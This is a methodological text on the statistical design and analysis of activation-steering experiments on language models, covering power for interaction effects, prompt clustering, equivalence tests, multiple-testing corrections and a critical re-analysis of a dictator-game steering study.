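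A vector for risk tolerance moved Phi 4's implied discount factor across a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3 at any strength. The Phi 4 result is a moved threshold, which is the only change a curve with a vertical slope can show. The discount factor can be calculated only when the choices switch clearly at a wage that the economic model can explain. If steering made some runs too erratic to qualify, the acceptance rates on either side of the switch would show it, but the discount factor would not.

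## How many prompts a test of changed dependence needs

An experiment with enough prompts to show that steering raises refusals may have far too few to show that steering changes how much refusals depend on harm. The change in dependence is a difference between two differences, so it combines the errors of four averages, and it is often smaller than the overall effect of steering.

### Where the factor of sixteen comes from

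The statistician Andrew Gelman calculated the cost in a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Suppose an experiment has *N* separate measurements, a quarter of them in each combination of steering (off or on) and request (harmless or harmful). The measurements in each quarter have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect of steering is its average effect across both kinds of request. Estimating it means subtracting one average of *N*/2 measurements from another, which gives a standard error of

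√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*

The interaction combines four averages of *N*/4 measurements, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*

The interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's. Gelman also assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. For example, steering might raise refusals by 15 percentage points for harmless requests and 25 for harmful ones, a main effect of 20 points and an interaction of 10. Relative to its standard error, the interaction is then a quarter as large as the main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so raising the interaction's ratio to match the main effect's takes 4² = 16 times as many measurements.

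### What happens when the sample is too small

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when the true effect has a stated size. At the usual 5% level, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 + 0.84). If a study has 80% power for the main effect, an interaction half that size is 1.4/2 = 0.7 standard errors from zero, because the interaction's standard error is twice as large. Its estimate will be significant about 10% of the time.

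The significant estimates will also be far too large. If the true value is 0.7 standard errors, only estimates that are by chance nearly three times that size or larger can pass the threshold. In Gelman's simulation, the significant estimates averaged 2.4 standard errors. If steering widened the gap between harmful and harmless requests by 10 points, the significant estimates of that change would average about 35 points.

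Low power also makes a significant result less likely to be true, as *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) explains. If 1,000 interactions are tested and 200 are real, tests with 80% power will detect 160 of the real ones and produce 40 false positives. With 10% power, they will detect only 20 real ones and still produce 40 false positives, so two-thirds of the reported interactions will be false.

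Replication rates are consistent with this. Schweizer and Köppel cite an analysis of replication projects in psychology and economics, in which 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. Low power is one possible cause of the lower rate for interactions. Another is that researchers may search for interactions after failing to find the main effect they expected, a practice Gelman warns against.

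### The factor depends on the expected pattern

Gelman's follow-up post describes sixteen as a default that depends on the pattern of effects. If *d*₀ and *d*₁ are again the effects of steering on harmless and harmful requests, the main effect is (*d*₀ + *d*₁)/2 and the interaction is *d*₁ − *d*₀. Compared with the main effect, the interaction needs a sample larger by a factor of

((*d*₀ + *d*₁) / (*d*₁ − *d*₀))²

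The first three rows below apply Gelman's examples to steering, and the last is the crossover example from the section on scales.

| Effect on harmless requests | Effect on harmful requests | Main effect | Interaction | Sample needed for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +15 points | +25 points | 20 | 10 | 16 times as large |
| +10 points | +30 points | 20 | 20 | 4 times as large |
| 0 points | +40 points | 20 | 40 | The same |
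| −5 points | +20 points | 7.5 | 25 | About a third as large |

The factor is below one only for a crossover. An intervention designed to affect only harmful requests, such as Lee and colleagues' conditional steering, belongs in the third row. A vector that increases refusals of all requests, but slightly more for harmful ones, belongs in the first row or needs an even larger sample.

The factor also depends on what counts as the main effect. The regression described earlier codes steering and harm as 0 or 1, so β₁ is the effect of steering on harmless requests alone. Only half the measurements contribute to that estimate, so its standard error is 2√2 × σ/√*N*. Detecting an interaction half the size of β₁ would therefore take 8 times the sample needed to detect β₁, rather than 16 times. If both factors are coded as −0.5 and 0.5, the steering coefficient is the average effect over both kinds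 of request. The choice of coding doesn't change the power of the test for the interaction.

Differences in coding also explain why Henson's results seem to contradict Gelman's. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial by Henson from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, simulated two-by-two experiments with 40 subjects and found the same power, about 35%, for the interaction and both main effects. Henson coded each factor as roughly −1 or 1 and gave all three effects the same coefficient. With that coding, equal coefficients mean that a treatment has an effect in one group and none in the other, which is the third row of the table. Henson and Gelman agree on the arithmetic but assume different patterns of effects.

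In Henson's simulations, interactions did become harder to detect when the inputs varied over a narrow range or were measured with error. Both problems could affect an experiment that uses rough ratings of harm, especially if most of its requests have similar ratings.

A comparison by Simonsohn (2014) on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, requires less guesswork about effect sizes. A first study measures an effect in one setting, using two groups of 50 people. A second study tests whether the effect disappears in another setting. To have the same power, the second study needs twice as many groups and twice as many people in each, or 400 people instead of 100. With only 50 people in each group, its power would be 51% if the first study's was 80%. If the effect shrinks by 70% instead of disappearing, the second study needs 800 people to match the first study's power.

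*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* (Sommet et al., 2023) classifies interactions into 12 types by whether the effect reverses, disappears or shrinks in the second group, and by how large the effects within each group are. For effect sizes that Sommet and colleagues consider typical in psychology, 80% power requires 256 participants for a reversal, 1,024 for a disappearance and 5,575 for a partial reduction. They estimated that the median power to detect a typical interaction was only 18% across 159 recent studies.

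Schweizer and Köppel point out that these sample sizes are only as reliable as the assumed effect sizes, and that a theory predicting a large interaction justifies a smaller sample. We can infer little about steering vectors from typical effects in psychology, so it helps to write down the four expected refusal rates before choosing a sample size.

### Counting minimal pairs

Gelman's calculation treats all *N* measurements as unrelated. In the design described earlier, each minimal pair supplies all four measurements and one difference in differences, *D*. For 80% power, the number of pairs is

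*n* = (2.8 × *s* / *δ*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation of *D* across pairs and *δ* is the change the experimenter wants to be able to detect. If the experimenter reads the answer probabilities directly, *s* is 1.2 log-odds and *δ* is 0.2, then *n* is about 280. Running every pair in all four conditions takes about 1,130 runs. A target of 0.1 would require four times as many.

Pairing can also reduce the interaction's disadvantage. Let *ρ* be the correlation, across pairs, between the effect of steering on the harmless version and its effect on the harmful version. If these effects vary equally, the standard error of the interaction is

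2 × √((1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*))

times that of the main effect. With no correlation, this is 2, as in Gelman's calculation. With a correlation of 0.6, it is 1. A positive correlation is likely because the two versions share most of their text, but its size will vary with the prompts and the vector.

Experiments that sample one yes-or-no answer in each condition need many more pairs. When the refusal rate is near one half, each answer has a variance of about 0.25. If the four answers are roughly independent, *D* has a variance of about 1. Detecting a change of 5 percentage points then takes (2.8 × 1/0.05)², or about 3,100 pairs. Near one half, 5 percentage points is about 0.2 log-odds, so reading the probabilities instead of sampling answers requires about one-eleventh as many pairs in this example.

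With sampled answers, about 200 pairs are enough to detect a 10-point main effect of steering, but they give only a 10% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction. Detecting that interaction as reliably as the main effect again takes sixteen times as many pairs.

All these numbers are for claims about a wider population of prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, notes that *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on questions in general. Similarly, a claim about only the 280 pairs in the experiment would need no allowance for the choice of prompts.

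### Why repeated answers do not replace new prompts

It is easier to ask a model the same question ten times than to write ten good minimal pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula for comparing two models that shows what repetition achieves. Extended to four conditions, it is

*s*² = *ω*² + *σ*²/*K*

Here *ω*² is the real variation in *D* between pairs, *σ*² is the total variance from sampling one answer in each condition, and *K* is the number of answers sampled per condition. Sampling more answers per condition reduces only the second term. The table continues the example above, with *ω*² = 0.09 and *σ*² = 0.91.

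| Answers sampled in each condition | Pairs needed | Total model runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,140 | 12,500 |
| 5 | 850 | 17,100 |
| 10 | 570 | 22,700 |
| 50 | 340 | 67,900 |
| None (probabilities read directly) | 280 | 1,130 |

The first few repetitions greatly reduce the number of pairs needed, which helps when pairs take a lot of work to write. But the total number of runs rises, and repetition can't reduce the number of pairs below 280. In a 198-question example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6.

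Messing compared ways of using a fixed budget on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new questions first and then new wordings of the instructions.

A similar problem arises when another language model scores written replies. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) reports simulated data in which a single rating had a reliability of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five ratings from the same model with the same instructions raised this to 0.78, while four ratings split across two models and two sets of instructions raised it to 0.88.

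Counting repeated answers as independent evidence makes standard errors too small. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, has 225 short scenarios, each run 30 times. Treating every run as independent would turn 225 observations into 6,750 and make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. A researcher can avoid this by averaging the repeated answers within each condition and then calculating one *D* for each pair.

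Repeating each prompt is necessary, however, to find out which pairs steering affects most. With one yes-or-no answer in each condition, *D* can be anything from −2 to 2 even if steering has the same effect on every pair. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that sampling noise can be mistaken for an effect of the prompt when each prompt is answered only once.

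### Prompts that share a template

Pairs built from the same sentence frame may respond to steering in similar ways, in which case each additional pair provides less new information. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

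Here *m* is the number of pairs per template, and *ρ* is now the correlation between values of *D* from the same template. The effective sample size is the total number of pairs divided by the design effect.

Suppose the 280 pairs come from 14 templates with 20 pairs each, and *ρ* is 0.1. The design effect is 2.9, so the experiment has the precision of only 97 independent pairs. Writing more pairs for the same templates helps less and less, because each template can provide at most the precision of 1/*ρ* = 10 independent pairs, which limits 14 templates to 140. With 5 pairs per template, the design effect falls to 1.4, and about 80 templates would provide the required precision.

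The relevant correlation is between values of *D*, not between refusal rates. A template that raises refusals equally in all four conditions doesn't change *D*, because the increases cancel. *Who Gets Named* (2026) shows that the effect of correlation depends on what is being compared. Its 2,400 answers to 120 prompts were equivalent to only 407 independent answers for comparisons between different prompts. Comparisons between models avoided this loss because every model answered every prompt. The same applies to steering, since each prompt can be answered with and without it.

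But pairing does not always remove the problem. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) compared two forms of feedback on 36 coding tasks, repeating each comparison 13 times. The design effect for the paired differences ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. In the worst case, the 468 pairs gave only as much information as about 38 independent pairs, barely more than the number of tasks. The researchers had originally calculated how many pairs they needed, but not how many tasks.

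To account for this, the regression has to let β₃ vary between templates or use clustered standard errors. A separate intercept for each template is not enough, because the intercept cancels out of *D*. If every template has the same number of pairs, the experimenter can also average *D* within each template and treat the averages as the data.

### Simulating power from a pilot

The formulas need values for the spread and the correlation, which the experimenter can estimate by running a small pilot. Simulation then gives the power of the planned analysis, including any complications that the formulas omit:

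1. Run several pairs from each of ten or more templates in all four conditions, and calculate *D* for every pair.
2. Subtract the pilot's average *D* from each value, then add the smallest change that would matter.
3. Draw templates at random, with replacement, up to the number planned for the main experiment. Draw pairs from each of them in the same way, keeping the four results for a pair together.
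4. Run the planned analysis on the simulated data and record whether the result is significant.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few thousand times. The share of significant results is the estimated power.

The second step matters because the pilot's average is too noisy to serve as the target. If the pilot overestimated the change, the main experiment would be too small. The experimenter can repeat the simulation with different numbers of templates and pairs to find a feasible design. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) did this for a test with eight items per template. At one effect size, power rose from 8% with 10 templates to 35% with 40 and 94% with 160.

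Pilots also give imprecise estimates of the spread. If 30 independent pairs have a standard deviation of 1.2, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.96 to 1.61, so the main experiment might need anywhere from 180 to 510 pairs. Planning for a value towards the upper end is sensible.

The plan should also allow for unusable answers. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) gave each of 100 simulated people every treatment, but the number of usable comparisons fell at high steering strengths because some outputs contained no valid score. If steering makes one answer in ten unusable, independently in the harmless and harmful versions, only 81% of pairs will have two usable answers. Those pairs may also be unrepresentative, because steering damaged them least.

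### Telling "no change" from "not enough data"

An interaction may fail to reach significance because the dependence did not change or because the experiment was too small to detect a change. The experimenter can tell which by comparing the interaction's confidence interval with the smallest change that would matter. In the invented results below, that change is 0.2 log-odds in either direction.

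| Estimated change in dependence | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.28 to 0.52 | Dependence increased by enough to matter |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 to 0.37 | Dependence increased, perhaps by too little to matter |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Dependence increased by too little to matter |
| 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.14 | No change large enough to matter |
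| 0.02 | 0.25 | −0.39 to 0.43 | Not enough data |

The last two experiments have the same estimate, and neither result is significant. Assuming a spread of 1.2, the first would have about 280 pairs and the second only 23. Dong and colleagues' equivalence tests of fitted slopes, described earlier, gave both kinds of result.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that a meaningful difference exists and requires evidence to reject it, as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains. One test checks whether the change is greater than −0.2, and another checks whether it is less than 0.2. Both pass at the 5% level exactly when the 90% interval for the change lies entirely between those limits.

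The experimenter should choose the limits before seeing the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a limit of 5 percentage points because the groups of models it compared differed by 30 to 48 points. The experimenter can instead report the smallest limits that the data would satisfy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this but treats the result as inconclusive when those limits are too wide to reasonably call negligible.

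In a very large experiment, by contrast, even an effect far too small to matter can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials, so it reported how large the effect could be instead of only testing whether it was zero.

Showing that nothing important changed takes slightly more data than detecting a change of the same size. If the true change is zero, the limits are ±0.2 and the spread is 1.2, then 80% power requires

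*n* = ((1.645 + 1.28) × 1.2/0.2)² ≈ 310 pairs

The value 1.28 replaces the usual 0.84 because the test can fail at either limit. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses 0.84 in its planning formula, which gives only about 60% power when the true difference is zero. It also notes that the required sample grows without bound as the true difference approaches the limit. If steering changed the dependence by 0.1, the experiment would need about 890 pairs to show that the change was smaller than 0.2.

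## Testing the change directly, with a dictator-game study re-examined

To show that steering changed how much a model's decisions depend on a persona's gender, a researcher needs to test the difference between gender's effect with steering and its effect without steering. Even in a large experiment, finding a significant effect with steering and no significant effect without it is not enough, because neither test compares the two effects with each other.

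### Why two separate tests do not make a comparison

Gelman gives an example in a blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The larger effect is significant (*p* = 0.012) and the smaller one is not. But the difference is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

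The problem also arises when *p*-values are far from the 5% line. A later post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), compares a *p*-value of 0.2, which almost everyone would ignore, with one of 0.005, which many would call strong evidence. If these came from two identical experiments, the two estimates would differ by only 1.1 standard errors.

Mismatched results are common even when nothing has changed. If an effect is the same with and without steering, and each test has 80% power, exactly one test will be significant in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of experiments. With 50% power, the figure is 50%. Treating such a mismatch as evidence of a change is a mistake that Data Colada lists among the reasons low-powered interaction studies so often appear to work.

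Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, counted how often researchers compare the significance levels of two effects instead of testing the difference between them. They reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals and found 157 that had reason to compare two effects. Of these, 78 tested the difference and 79 compared significance levels at least once. About a third of the mistaken articles would probably have reached the same conclusion with the right test. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues also warn about claims that an effect is specific to one brain area because it is significant there and not in others, and about colour-coded maps, which can lead readers to compare significant spots with blank ones.

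The correct test divides the difference by its own standard error:

*z* = (*b*₁ − *b*₀) / √(SE₁² + SE₀²)

Here *b*₁ is the input's effect with steering, *b*₀ is its effect without steering, and SE₁ and SE₀ are their standard errors. The formula applies when the two effects come from separate trials. If the same prompts appear in both conditions, the experimenter should use the difference in differences for each pair, *D*, described earlier.

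### Ma's dictator game

In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B while it played the dictator game. The article's central claim is that manipulating vectors for variables such as gender "can substantially alter how those variables relate to the model's decision making", which is a claim that steering changes how the decisions depend on those variables.

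The model had $20 and decided how much to transfer to a recipient. In each trial, Ma randomly chose the gender and age of the model's persona, whether it would meet the recipient afterwards, and the framing of the game. The "give" framing allowed only gifts, while the "take" framing also let the model take the recipient's money. At the end of each trial, the model had to calculate how much money each player had. Ma analysed only the 571 of 1,000 unsteered trials in which it did this correctly. The model gave half the money in 371 of these trials and nothing in the other 200.

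A logistic regression estimated how each input affected the log-odds of giving.

| Input | Coefficient without steering | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "Give" framing | 1.059 | 0.696 to 1.423 |
| Will meet the recipient | 0.815 | 0.439 to 1.192 |
| Female persona | 0.211 | −0.153 to 0.575 |
| Each year of age | 0.001 | −0.015 to 0.017 |

To build the steering vector, Ma subtracted the average activation for male personas from the average for female personas. Ma then removed whatever this gender vector shared with similar vectors for age, framing and future meeting, and kept only the part of the result that lay along the decision direction. The decision direction is the average activation when the model gives $10 minus the average when it gives nothing.

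Ma added the result at each of 31 layers and 61 strengths, from −30 to 30. Each of the 1,891 combinations had 1,000 new trials and its own regression. The gender coefficient was significantly different from zero in 320 combinations (16.9%), and in 315 of those it was positive. The coefficient's correlation with steering strength was below 0.05 in absolute value.

Ma takes the 320 significant results as evidence that steering influences the model's decisions, and suggests that researchers could choose a combination to get the effect size they want. Ma also acknowledges that the results show no clear pattern and that theory predicted a stronger correlation with strength, and attributes this to complex interactions inside the model.

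### What an unchanged coefficient would produce

The 320 tests compare the gender coefficient with zero, but the claim is that it differs from its value without steering. Ma does not report that comparison. The independent re-analysis below uses the published figures, so it is only approximate.

The baseline interval for gender is 0.728 wide, which implies a standard error of 0.728/3.92, or about 0.186. The steered runs had slightly more usable trials (615 on average), so their standard error should be about 0.179. If the true coefficient stayed the same in every combination, chance alone would produce roughly these numbers of significant results:

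| | Significant and positive | Significant and negative | Share of all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True coefficient always 0 | 47 | 47 | 5% |
| True coefficient always 0.18 | 320 | 3 | 17% |
| True coefficient always 0.211 | 410 | 2 | 22% |
| Ma's results | 315 | 5 | 17% |

A constant coefficient of 0.211 would produce more significant results than Ma found. A constant coefficient of 0.18, well within the baseline's margin of error, would produce almost exactly the observed numbers. That value would also explain why nearly all the significant coefficients were positive, even at negative steering strengths. The unsteered model may slightly favour giving when its persona is female, and each run of 1,000 trials had about a one-in-six chance of detecting this.

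An earlier version of the article, Ma (2025), *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation*, includes a map of the coefficients with a colour scale from −0.525 to 0.665. The highest coefficient is about 1.8 standard errors above the baseline of 0.211 ((0.665 − 0.211)/√(0.186² + 0.179²)), which would not be significant even if it were the only combination tested.

The lowest result is about 2.9 standard errors below the baseline, which would be significant on its own but is not remarkable as the most extreme of 1,891 results. However, it is almost 4 standard errors below 0.18, which would be unusual even in a search this large, so the combination that produced it would be worth running again.

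The weak correlation with steering strength is more informative than the count of significant results. If the coefficients varied about as much as sampling error predicts, a correlation of 0.05 means that raising the strength from −30 to 30 changed the gender coefficient by about 0.03 on average across layers. Allowing for sampling error, the average change could be as large as about 0.06. Steering could still have had larger effects that cancelled between layers or were not linear in strength. The results are therefore compatible with no change in the model's dependence on gender, but they do not rule one out.

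### Were the 284 combinations specific to gender?

Ma's best argument for precise control is that 284 of the 320 combinations (89%) significantly affected only the gender coefficient. But the analysis compared the gender coefficient with zero and the other coefficients with their baseline values. For the others, it counted a change only if the two 95% intervals did not overlap. When the standard errors are equal, that requires a difference of about 2.8 times its standard error, instead of the usual 1.96. By that stricter test, even the highest gender coefficient would count as unchanged.

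The 89% is also close to what an arbitrary selection of combinations would give. In Ma's appendix, the coefficient for meeting the recipient counts as changed in about 240 of the 1,891 combinations, the age coefficient in two and the framing coefficient in none. So about 87% of all combinations, including those where the gender coefficient was not significant, left the other inputs "unaffected".

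Ma suggests that the changes in the meeting coefficient reflect a link between gender and social distance, which studies of human generosity have also found. The published figures imply that this coefficient averaged about 0.3 across the grid, compared with 0.815 in the baseline run, which looks like a large drop in how much the decisions depend on meeting.

However, the grid includes strength 0, where the model is not steered, so it contains 31 further runs of the unsteered model, one for each layer. According to the colour scale in Ma's appendix, no combination had a meeting coefficient more than 0.007 above the baseline. If the baseline run were typical of the unsteered model, about half of those 31 runs should have exceeded it. More likely, the baseline was unusual, either by chance or because that run differed in some other way.

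This may also explain why steered trials passed the arithmetic check more often than baseline ones. Ma proposes that steering nudged the model towards clearer decisions. But the number of passes per combination had a standard deviation of 15.3, and chance would produce 15.4 if every combination had the same pass rate, so a strength of 30 seems to have affected the pass rate no more than a strength of 0.

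### The same vector for every persona

The design also made a change in dependence unlikely. For a small intervention, Ma gives the approximation

new decision ≈ old decision + *m* × (**g** · **p**)

where *m* is the steering strength, **p** is the added vector and **g** describes how sensitive the decision is to each part of the activations. Male and female personas receive the same vector. If **g** is also the same for both, steering raises or lowers giving equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The additive equation of Bigelow and colleagues makes the same prediction for log-odds.

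A change in the gap requires **g** to differ between the personas:

change in the gap ≈ *m* × (**g**(female) − **g**(male)) · **p**

This is possible because the later layers are nonlinear, but the approximation doesn't predict whether the gap should grow or shrink. It does predict a change in how often the model gives anything at all. Ma's expectation that the gender coefficient would rise with steering strength would make more sense if the experiment had added the vector for female personas and subtracted it for male ones. But then the experimenter would be supplying the extra dependence on gender.

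There is a further problem with the vector itself. The part of any vector that lies along the decision direction is just a multiple of the decision direction:

**p** = (**v** · **d** / |**d**|²) × **d**

Here **v** is the gender vector after the overlaps are removed, and **d** is the decision direction. Gender determines only the length of **p** and whether it points along **d** or in the opposite direction. A vector built from age in the same way would lie on the same line. The intervention pushes the model towards or away from giving $10, whoever the persona is, although Ma chose this step to avoid side effects and describes the intervention as specific to gender.

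The steering was probably very weak too. Ma found that the framing vector pointed in almost the same direction as the decision. Removing everything the gender vector shared with framing therefore removed most of what it shared with the decision. The remaining overlap, **v** · **d**, was about 0.01 or less, compared with as much as 10 for framing. Even when multiplied by 30, the vector may have been too small to affect the model noticeably.

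### Dropping trials after the intervention

Ma assigned the inputs at random but then discarded every trial that failed the arithmetic check. The check came after steering and the decision, so both could have influenced which trials remained. Some selection clearly occurred even without steering. In Ma's baseline data, 58.5% of the passing trials used the "give" framing and 57.6% involved no future meeting, although random assignment should have made both figures close to 50%.

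Selection of this kind can create a change in dependence when no decision has changed. Among the trials that pass,

odds of giving = odds in all trials × (pass rate when the model gives / pass rate when it does not)

Suppose male and female personas both give in 60% of all trials, with and without steering. Steering makes the arithmetic fail in half of the trials where a female persona gives nothing, and every other trial passes. Out of every 100 trials with a female persona, 60 gifts and 20 refusals remain, so female personas appear to give 75% of the time. The rate for male personas is still 60%. The gender coefficient rises from 0 to 0.69, although steering affected only the arithmetic.

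The steady pass rate across Ma's grid makes a large effect of this kind less likely there, but opposite changes for male and female personas could cancel out in the total. Analysing every trial with a readable decision, whether or not the later arithmetic is correct, avoids this problem. The experimenter should also report the pass rate for each combination of steering, gender and decision. If steering leaves some trials with no readable decision, the experimenter can keep them in the analysis by treating "no decision" as a third outcome.

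### One model for all the trials

Instead of running 1,891 regressions, a researcher could test Ma's claim by fitting one logistic regression to all the trials:

log-odds of giving = *a* + *b*ₗ × *m* + *c* × *F* + *d*ₗ × (*m* × *F*) + other inputs + (*m* × other inputs)

*F* is 1 for a female persona and 0 for a male one, and the subscript *l* stands for the layer. The claim concerns *d*ₗ, which is how much each unit of steering at layer *l* changes the effect of gender, and corresponds to β₃ in the earlier regression. A single joint test can check whether all 31 values of *d*ₗ are zero.

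This model assumes that effects change linearly with strength. The researcher can check this by giving each strength its own term, or by adding *m*² and *m*² × *F*. A claim about gender in particular also needs the comparison described earlier with a second input factor, which could be framing.

Ma's existing trials would make this a powerful test. The 31 runs at strength 0 would estimate the unsteered gender coefficient with a standard error of about 0.03 instead of 0.186. Across all layers, about 1.2 million usable trials would give 80% power to detect an average change of 0.04 between strengths −30 and 30. For a single layer, the test could detect a change of about 0.2, before correcting for testing multiple layers. The conclusion would still apply mainly to one version of the game's instructions.

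### Correcting for a search over layers and strengths

A researcher who tries many layers and strengths will find some significant results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study that scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Without a correction for the number of tests, the analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper reproduces the problem with a language model that has random weights and so has learned nothing. Several combinations of layer and activation pattern still correlated significantly with the sentiment of film reviews.

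The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 1,891 tests, a result must be at least about 4.2 standard errors from its comparison value. None of Ma's gender coefficients appears to be that far from either zero or the baseline. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping when a product exceeds 0.05. Both methods remain valid when the tests are related, as they are when the same prompts appear at every strength.

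*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) shows how correcting for multiple tests can change a conclusion. The experiment steered a model's output in two opposite directions at six strengths. At strength 4, the 95% intervals for both directions excluded zero, but Holm's method gave adjusted *p*-values of 0.0549, so neither result was significant after correction. The correction covered only the tests within each strength, so the paper treats the full range of strengths as descriptive.

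Searching through combinations also exaggerates the size of the effect. If Ma's true gender coefficient is 0.18 for every combination, a researcher who picks the one that gave 0.665 should expect about 0.18 when repeating it. Testing on separate prompts, as recommended earlier, avoids both problems. Shih and colleagues, for example, chose their layer and strength on calibration data and then tested them on 64 new prompts. Ma also recommends that future researchers decide on the interventions and criteria for success in advance.

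Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, fixed the layer and the analysis before the main test, then compared their steering vector with three sets of control directions. Their experience shows that the number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. If *k* of *B* control directions have at least as large an effect as the real vector, the *p*-value is

*p* = (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1)

Luo and colleagues used 320 controls in each set because, with 100, the smallest possible *p*-value after correcting for three sets would have been 3/101, or about 0.03, which is above their 1% threshold. The vector's average effect exceeded all the controls in two sets, but four controls in the third set exceeded it, giving *p* = 5/321 = 0.016. They treat this as a failure to establish that the effect was specific, not as proof that it wasn't.

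Control directions can also correct for searching over layers and strengths when there is no separate test set. The experimenter repeats the entire search with each control direction and records the largest change in dependence at any layer or strength. The real vector passes if its own largest change exceeds at least 95% of those maximums. This method accounts for the similarity between neighbouring layers, which Bonferroni's correction ignores. But 99 control directions require 99 more searches, so the method is more practical with a few layers and strengths than with 1,891 combinations.

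## Finding which inputs alter the effect of steering

Ma varied the layer and strength and looked at one input factor. But researchers often have a single vector and want to know which features of a prompt determine its effect. This matters because the same vector often makes a behaviour more likely on some prompts and less likely on others.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study how the effect of steering varies from prompt to prompt. They built vectors for 40 datasets, most about a single behaviour or trait, and fitted a line for each test question relating the log-odds of the behaviour to steering strength. In every dataset, stronger steering made the behaviour less likely on some questions, and in several datasets it did so on almost half.

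Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would make steering more reliable. They used 36 datasets, the Llama-2-7B chat model and seven types of training prompt. Each type included one or more of a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. They computed each vector from 250 training questions and tested it at strength 1 on 500 others. All seven types raised the log-odds of the behaviour on average, but lowered them on 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on the type. For individual datasets, this share ranged from 3% to 50%.

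Sampling noise cannot explain these reversals, because Braun and colleagues measured the log-odds directly, and neither can a change of scale, because it never alters the direction of an effect. But the percentages count a tiny shift the same as a large one. A vector with no systematic effect on a behaviour would raise the log-odds on about half the questions and lower them on the rest, so a share of 50% may only mean that the vector has no such effect.

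For each training question, Braun and colleagues subtracted the activation for one answer from the activation for the other. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets where these differences pointed more closely in the same direction as the final vector. The same was true of datasets where the activations for the two answers were further apart along the vector relative to their spread, a distance calculated in the same way as *d*′.

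Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extends the study and explains the first predictor. The steering vector is the average of the individual differences, so differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel and make it shorter. On average, the individual differences were more than four times as long as the vector in the least steerable datasets and about twice as long in the most steerable ones.

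The thesis also reports that linear classifiers could separate the two kinds of activation even in datasets where steering worked badly. This is weak evidence, because the classifiers' training and test data were the same 1,000 activations. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear classifier can usually separate 1,000 examples even if their labels are random.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* found a similar pattern in six newer models and 38 datasets. Its predictor, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance of the activations within each class, had a correlation of 0.76 with the average effect of steering. In artificial data with a known true direction, the same ratio closely tracked how well the estimated vector matched that direction.

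These predictors help a researcher choose a behaviour to steer, but they do not identify the prompts on which steering will backfire. The thesis suggests that the vector may partly determine which prompts these are. Vectors from different types of training prompt tended to succeed on the same datasets, with correlations often above 0.8, but correlations across individual questions were much lower, and some were negative. If a fixed feature of each question determined whether steering worked on it, vectors for the same behaviour should have succeeded and failed on the same questions.

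### Dividing up the spread of effects

Suppose steering raises the log-odds of refusal by 1.5 on one prompt and lowers them by 0.5 on another, more harmful one. The difference may come from the prompts' wording rather than how harmful they are. It may also come from the order of the answers, because a vector that partly promotes the letter "A" will raise the log-odds of refusal if "A" is the refusal and lower them otherwise. Tan and colleagues found such effects even though they had balanced the letters when building their vectors.

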